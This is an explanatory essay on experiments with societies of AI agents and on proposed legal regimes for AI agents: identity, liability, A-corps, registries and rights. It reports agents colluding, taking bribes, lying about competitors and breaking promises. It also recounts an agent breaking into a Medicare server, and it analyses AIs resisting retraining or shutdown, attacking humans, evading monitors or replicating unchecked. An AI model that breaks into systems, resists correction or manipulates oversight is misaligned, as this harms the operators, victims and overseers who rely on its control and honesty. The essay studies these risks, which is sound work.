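Zhang and Shang also ran one world without productive work. Its agents sent 76 public messages and held elections but never transferred energy to each other, whereas agents in the 12 worlds described above made 86 transfers. Zhang and Shang take this as a sign that exchange among agents depends on production. The evidence is weak because two of the 12 worlds with work also had no transfers, so their absence in a single world without work could easily be chance.

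Paying a leader can make the position more attractive to agents who will trade favours for it. In a game run by Seyedin and colleagues, only Claude and Qwen agents made private deals when the manager received no salary. When the manager earned five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents made them too, and only GPT-4o agents never did. Most models also broke more promises when punishment was anonymous. Groups of agents running the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, although good managers might also be re-elected.

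S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had agents run simulated institutions such as a treasury and a parliament. Another model checked the transcripts for corruption. The table gives the share of runs in which that model found at least one clear case of abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | "Communist" design | "Socialist" design | "Federal" design |
|---|---|---|---|
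| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The labels refer to simplified designs, not real countries. The "socialist" design, which spread authority and oversight more widely, had the least corruption with the first two models, but the worst design differed between them. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the design matters more than the model, except for models that are corrupt under every design. The results show that AI officials can be corrupt more clearly than they show how to prevent it, because most figures come from only about ten runs.

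### Laws that the agents write themselves

Researchers chose the rules in these experiments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents that shared a fishery wrote their own rules. They proposed laws as short computer programs, which became binding if a majority voted for them. A law could limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven fish a round, so the group needed 35. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 runs with eight different models.

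| Supply of fish | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance looks large but is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). Under the worst scarcity, laws made almost no difference. The lake could still have fed four agents, so expelling one early would have saved the rest. Agents often proposed expulsions, but only 1.6% of these laws passed when the preview shown to voters named the agents to be expelled. Most of the proposals under the worst scarcity would have expelled at least two agents, more than necessary. Even agents that would have stayed voted for such laws only 18% of the time.

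A dictator who could pass laws without a vote raised the success rate from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that chance could explain. A shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because the agents used the reserve to keep all five members alive. Letting the models reason at length also raised it to 27.5%, but these groups survived by expelling members. In the common-pot game, reasoning had been associated with less cooperation. The results may differ because agents who reason carefully in that game see that they can profit by contributing nothing, while those in the fishery see that the group will collapse unless someone leaves.

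Agents' votes also depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a separate test, agents voted for the same expulsion law 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. At least two thirds of voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so most had noticed what the law did.

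### What the experiments support

The experiments suggest that rules work better when agents are penalised for breaking them. The strongest evidence comes from the simulated market, where penalties were far more effective than a written ban. The comparison of mixed groups with and without a manager supports the same conclusion, as do the elections, which mattered only when the winner controlled the work. Agents also tried to use enforcement to gain an advantage, filing false reports to remove competitors and trading favours for the manager's job.

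The wording of a prompt can still matter, though not always. Zhang and Shang found that agents behaved much the same when the researchers removed an instruction to survive or replaced political terms with neutral ones. But Rehm found that under the worst scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 2.5% of the time when an added sentence told them to look after their own interests, and 91% of the time when the added sentence was about their duty to the community. So a stated rule may be weak when it conflicts with profit, while a small change in the prompt can decide a vote on which the agents have no settled view.

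These worlds contain only two to 64 agents, and no new competitors arrive. By late 2026, most of the models tested were well behind the best available. Stronger models might find ways around a monitor's thresholds that GPT-5 Mini missed, or they might be better at keeping agreements. The results on reasoning conflict, so they are little help in predicting which.

Agents may also be repeating what people have written about such situations. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round game with a common pot. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, yet they did not cut their contributions in the last round, when contributing could no longer affect later play. Teo concludes that the models recall a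 strategy for a type of game instead of working one out.

One of Zhang and Shang's experiments is consistent with this. When energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell from 41 to 1, but agents kept fighting elections and trading votes for work they no longer needed. The false reports are harder to explain this way, because the same trained model lied about competitors in the advertising setting but mostly told the truth about them in the fishing setting. An agent that will misuse a reporting system is a problem for the operator whether it worked out the trick or remembered it, but the distinction matters more in situations people have never written about.

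Models may also suspect that they are being tested, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research showing that this can change a model's behaviour. An agent that recognises a simulated market might collude more freely because there are no real customers, or collude less because it expects someone to grade it. This would affect comparisons between rules less if the agents were equally suspicious under all of them, but repeating a compliance notice every round might make an agent suspect a test of obedience.

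The most serious limitation is that researchers often supply an enforcer that nobody can bribe. The monitor in the simulated market was a fixed program that applied its schedule to everyone. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), simulated people committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Judges could be corrupt, but the researchers set the probability of a corrupt ruling, so nobody could raise it by paying a judge. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues and by S P and Kumaraguru, AI agents held authority instead, and favours and abuses of office appeared.

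Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test whether their penalties would still work if firms could influence the monitor. A firm facing a fine of 400 would gain by paying the monitor any smaller amount to ignore the offence. Doubling the fine would deter more firms from colluding if the monitor stayed honest, but it would also double the largest bribe worth paying.

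## Proposed property, identity and liability rules for AI agents

In the experiments, a program could always identify which agent had broken a rule and take the fine from that agent's account. A court has to work out who caused a harm and find the same party again months later. It also needs property to seize or somebody who is liable for the damage. People and companies usually meet these needs, but an AI agent owns nothing, may exist for a few minutes, and may be one of hundreds of identical copies.

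AI agents have no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, which AI agents are not, so saying that they should follow the law is like saying that cows should. He proposes giving agents duties without making them persons. Other proposals start from identity, property or access, and a 2026 break-in at an Australian government website is a useful test of them.

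### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then found a way to send commands, without an account or password, to the server behind a public page of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

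The agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

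| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the weakness in the server | 15 September | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 |

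A law that gave companies three days to report a breach after discovering it would have saved at least 26 of these 92 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because OpenAI found the incident only when it looked back over billions of training and evaluation runs. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look, so the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work, or punish companies less for breaches they find themselves. The agency must also be ready to receive the report. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

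This break-in was easy to attribute because OpenAI had records of what its agent did and came forward. If an anonymous customer had run a freely downloadable model on rented computers, the agency might never have discovered the break-in or learned who did it.

### A responsible human or a new legal person

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that states had to build identity systems for people too. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to tax and conscript its subjects. In Athens, a man had to register in his father's village before he could own land or enforce a contract in court.

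They compare two ways of giving the courts a defendant. In the first, every agent that makes a contract must have a registered human or company that is liable for everything it does. This would suit the Medicare case, since OpenAI ran the agent itself. It works less well if a shopkeeper buys an agent and tells it to raise sales, and it hacks a competitor. Courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and a principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority he gave or appeared to give. The more general the instructions, the harder it is to say what that authority covers.

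The second way is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. Victims could then sue the agent, but they would recover damages only if it had assets a court could seize.

In an invented example, an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage, and a safety check that costs 5 would remove the risk. The check is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of 10, and an owner who must pay for all damage will buy it. If the agent is instead a legal person with assets of 200, it can lose only that amount, or 2 on average, so it does better without the check. The check would pay for itself only if the agent had at least 500 to lose.

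A court may not need to treat an AI agent as a legal person to decide who answers for its conduct. Gervais and Nay separate the two questions, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their paper. A court could attribute the agent's conduct to its developer or user and leave the agent without any legal status. This avoids holding liable an agent that has no money to pay damages, but it does not solve the shopkeeper's problem.

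A lasting identity would also let trading partners keep a record of how an agent has behaved. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify such records. They also ask whether agents should be free to trade these records, which would let a swindler buy a clean one.

### Counting agents that can copy themselves

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

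They distinguish two problems. Thin identity means tying each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity means finding which agents share a set of goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. They think courts need both. If a shop worker commits a murder that his employer could not have foreseen, punishing only the employer would give the worker, who is best able to prevent the crime, no reason to do so.

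A hypothetical pair of twin sisters, Anna and Betty, illustrates how thick identity can go wrong. Suppose Betty commits crimes and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody. If each sister is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own savings before a court can take them. The law should treat the sisters as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair.

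Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its official acts would need a digital certificate. Nobody would have to decide in advance which agents belong together, because an agent that controlled an A-corp's money and computing power would share that control only with agents it trusted to pursue the same goals. Any other agent might waste or steal those resources. If the agents in control chose badly, their A-corp would run out of resources and disappear.

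This argument explains why an A-corp might come to act like a single agent, but it gives less reason to expect the A-corp to obey the law. A-corps survive by keeping and increasing their resources, and a crime that nobody traces to them does that as well as honest work does. A certificate is also little help against an agent that breaks into a system, because the agent would not present it. The Medicare agent got in without identifying itself to the server. Investigators would have to trace such an agent through the computers it ran on.

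Copying can also defeat the threat of seizure. In the example above, an A-corp with 500 has just enough at stake to make the safety check worth buying. If its owner divides the money among ten A-corps, the one that takes the risk can lose only 50, or 0.5 on average. Owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They would also have to disclose who they are, which makes it easier to spot ten A-corps with one owner.

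### Registries, bonds and companies without people

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes a registry with three levels. The lowest gives an agent a unique identifier. The second gives it a defined legal form and rewards its owner with limited liability. The third requires a bond, money set aside in advance that a program can pay out, and a contract that settles how the parties will resolve disputes. Courts could withdraw limited liability from owners who abuse it.

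A bond directly addresses the problem of being unable to pay damages. In the example, a bond of 500 makes the safety check worthwhile, and a bond of 1,000 would also pay the victim in full. Insurance could do the same while tying up less money. An insurer would charge at least 10 a year for an agent without the check and could charge almost nothing for one with it, if it could tell the two apart. To do so, insurers would need records of past accidents, which Werbach expects the registry to supply.

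He thinks owners would join for the legal protection and insurance, so the system would sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they propose making access to American markets and computing power depend on joining. They are probably right about the most dangerous agents. A careful company gains from registering because its customers can check the registry, but a thief has no reason to register. A bank can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but a website owner has no such choice when an agent breaks in.

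Some proposals would not require a human owner. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in June 2026, in which human shareholders would be optional. Milei argued that AIs making independent decisions could not exist without limited liability. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. Without human shareholders, victims would also have no person left to sue. A large compulsory bond would answer part of Harari's objection by giving the company something to lose before bankruptcy.

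### Markets kept partly apart

The rules above are meant to make agents answer for harm in the ordinary economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider giving agents their own markets, which they call sandbox economies. A sandbox economy is permeable if events inside it can easily affect the human economy, and impermeable if they cannot. They worry about a crash too fast for people to keep up with, like that of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off share prices within minutes.

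A separate currency could act as a partial barrier. If the agent currency loses 90% of its value, people who hold 50 worth of it lose 45, and people who hold 800 worth lose 720. But a fully sealed market would be useless, and the more useful the market becomes, the more of the currency people will want to hold. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is. Each company can gain by connecting its own agents to real customers, even if everyone would be safer behind a barrier. They therefore expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident.

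They also suggest giving each user an equal amount of agent currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power. If two people want the same hotel room, the one whose agent gives way could receive payment and spend it on something that matters more to her. By a test they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the auction would be fair if nobody preferred what another user ended up with. But equal money does not ensure equal results. In experiments, more capable assistants negotiated better deals, and users might compete for ever faster negotiators, as trading firms competed to trade microseconds faster.

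### Acting through an agent on someone else's platform

Agents also need access to other people's property, such as websites. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user may let an agent operate her account on a website. The agent could do only what she could do there herself, and she could withdraw her permission at any time. Zhang and Xu compare letting the platform decide, letting the user decide, and requiring the platform to admit any agent with a safety certificate.

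Suppose a developer spends 30 adapting a shopping agent to one website and can then earn 50 from users. If the website's owner is allowed to block the agent, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half of the earnings. The developer would be left with 25, less than the 30 spent, so a developer who foresees this won't adapt the agent. Economists call this a hold-up. Now suppose the agent exposes other people's data, causing harm of 40 that safeguards costing 10 would prevent.

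| Who decides | What the developer does | Developer's profit | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Builds nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The user | Builds without safeguards | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| The user, if the agent has a certificate | Builds with safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the harm were only 5, user control would give a total of 15 and beat certification. Zhang and Xu likewise conclude that the best rule varies. They contrast a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over shopping agents with one between WeChat and Doubao. Shopping agents mostly save their users time, whereas an agent inside a messaging account reads messages from people who never agreed to it.

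Their simulations illustrate the theory but do not estimate the effects in either dispute. Much would depend on who issues the certificates. A platform that wrote the standard could design it so that its competitors failed. Published conditions that anyone can meet would work more like New York's banking law of the 1830s.

### Rights as a route to peace

These proposals assume that humans can enforce the rules. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) asks what happens when AIs become strong enough to resist. The paper focuses on moderately powerful systems, roughly as capable as humans, which might defeat us but would run a serious risk in trying. Weaker systems pose little threat because people can switch them off, and the law could do little about much stronger ones.

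The proposals start from the fact that an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to reprogram it or replace it with one whose goals match better. The AI has reason to resist, because it would no longer pursue its present goals if it were reprogrammed or deleted. Humans who see it resist have more reason to strike quickly, and the AI can foresee this. The two sides are in something like what philosophers call a state of nature, where no authority protects either from the other.

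Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The numbers in the matrix are invented, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

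Legal duties backed by punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects humans to switch it off has little more to lose. A right not to be switched off also fails in this example, because it shifts payoff from humans to AIs without raising the total payoff of 6 from peace. Each side needs at least 5 to give up attacking, so 6 is not enough for both. Such a right might work with other payoffs, but nobody knows the real payoffs. Humans would also struggle to promise credibly to keep honouring the right as AIs became more capable.

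Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Contracts could work for small exchanges but not for a peace treaty, because after a breach of the treaty there might be nobody left to sue. For example, humans could offer an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue would protect it from people who damage it. None of this depends on AIs being conscious, and corporations already have these rights.

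Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and war would end all future exchanges. If those exchanges are worth 4 to each side, peace is worth 7 instead of 3. A surprise attack is worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent.

War remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. With these numbers, each side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. In the original game, each side did better by fighting however much it trusted the other. Law can help even if it cannot physically restrain anyone, because it can give millions of people and AIs the shared expectation they need of how others will behave.

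Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically fight less often. This pattern only loosely supports the idea that trade discourages conflict, because peace also increases trade, and Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

The game-theoretic model also treats humanity as one player, but humans as a whole might gain from giving AIs rights while the companies that own the AIs lose. A developer that spent billions on an AI would receive nothing from the AI's contracts if the AI kept all its earnings, and might not build the next one. The A-corp, which Salib and Goldstein also helped to design, avoids this by making humans the owners, but the AI then has less of its own to protect.

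### Who would enforce the peace

The most serious objection is that a legal order lasts only as long as its enforcers are able and willing to uphold it. Suppose that trade with humans is worth 4 a year to the AIs, or 80 over twenty years, and that everything humans own would be worth 100 to them. If a war would cost them 30 and they have an even chance of winning, they can expect to gain 20 from it, so they do better to keep trading. If they become certain to win at a cost of 5, they can expect 95 and would gain more by attacking. They would also gain more by attacking at the original odds and cost if trade with humans became worth less than 1 a year.

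Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power partly for this reason. They argue that this period could last a long time, because humans may have something to sell even after AIs surpass them at everything. For example, an AI might be able to write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect two buildings. The AI then gives up ten reports for each building it inspects, and the person gives up half a report. Both gain if the AI gives the person five reports for each inspection.

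But this arithmetic leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. The two inspections she does each hour are worth at most 20 reports to the AI. If the land and energy that support her could run AIs that write 25 reports an hour, the AIs would gain more by taking her land than by trading with her. Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain from trade while each keeps its property, but it gives the stronger side no reason to respect that property.

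Humans may also break the agreement. As AIs accumulated savings, a government in difficulty would be tempted to take them, and at first the AIs would have neither votes nor an army. Some of Russia's richest people lost their companies through the courts despite holding valid titles. An AI that knew this might not expect its own property rights to last.

The best reply is that many people would lose if a government seized AIs' property. People who were owed work or money by AIs might protect AIs' rights, much as creditors in Parliament had reason to protect England's public debt after 1688. This protection would weaken if a few companies held most of the contracts. It would also fail to protect humans if the police and courts came to depend on AIs.

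### When machines make machines

Markets can fail people even if nobody attacks anyone. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh summarise, AI machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that multiply faster than one for one, and buyers cannot always tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, the whole economy consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

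In the model, prices cannot prevent such waste, because they do not steer resources away from machines that buyers fail to recognise as mutants. Economists normally expect competitive markets to avoid this waste. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, nobody can be made better off than in a competitive equilibrium without making someone else worse off.

A simpler example shows how quickly mutants can take over. Suppose that each sound machine leaves one successor per generation, while each mutant leaves 1.1 by diverting materials that people wanted for other things. If one machine in 1,000 is a mutant at the start, mutants make up half of the machines after about 73 generations and 999 in 1,000 after about 145. They spread because they copy themselves faster, even though they are worth less to the people who buy them. In this way they resemble the predators in the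 model of raiders and producers, but they don't need violence.

Inspectors from outside the market could stop this particular takeover by removing more than one in eleven mutants in every generation. This would become harder if machines that were better at hiding survived to make more copies. Ely and Szentes show that working markets are not enough to protect human consumption, but their result depends on machines controlling some of their own reproduction. Today people decide how many chips to make and which models to run on them. A registry that limited who could start new copies would protect people mainly by keeping them in charge of those decisions.

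### Which historical conditions would have to hold

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system has agents that pursue their own goals, follow shared rules and act autonomously at large scale. So nobody has seen these proposals work in a real society of agents, and historical comparisons are only partial.

The German princes could stop a knight's raids by destroying his castle because he could not be in two places. An AI agent with copies on other computers may lose almost nothing when someone deletes one. A penalty therefore has to fall on something the copies share and cannot duplicate, and computing power is the best candidate. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes this point about A-corps, whose listed assets a court could confiscate.

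Data centres are large and hard to hide, which makes them more like land than code. The Perpetual Public Peace of 1495 could threaten offenders with the loss of their fiefs because land stays where it is. But most agents would rent their computers. The companies that own the data centres would then have a role like that of the German princes. They could enforce a ban, but they could also overlook offences by a good customer.

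Punishment after the event is less useful against agents because they act so quickly. The Medicare agent acted in the early hours of one morning, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it three months later. Medieval victims also waited a long time for justice, but a knight could do only so much damage in that time. Rules for agents would have to rely more on limits that apply beforehand, such as spending caps, narrow permissions, or delays before large transfers become final.

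An agent created for a single task won't exist next year, so its incentives are closer to those of Olson's roving bandit than to those of his stationary one. Even a long-running agent may expect its developer to replace it soon. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, less than two years after releasing it. An A-corp could last for decades, but the AI managing it would care about the years after its own replacement only if it expected its successor to share its goals.
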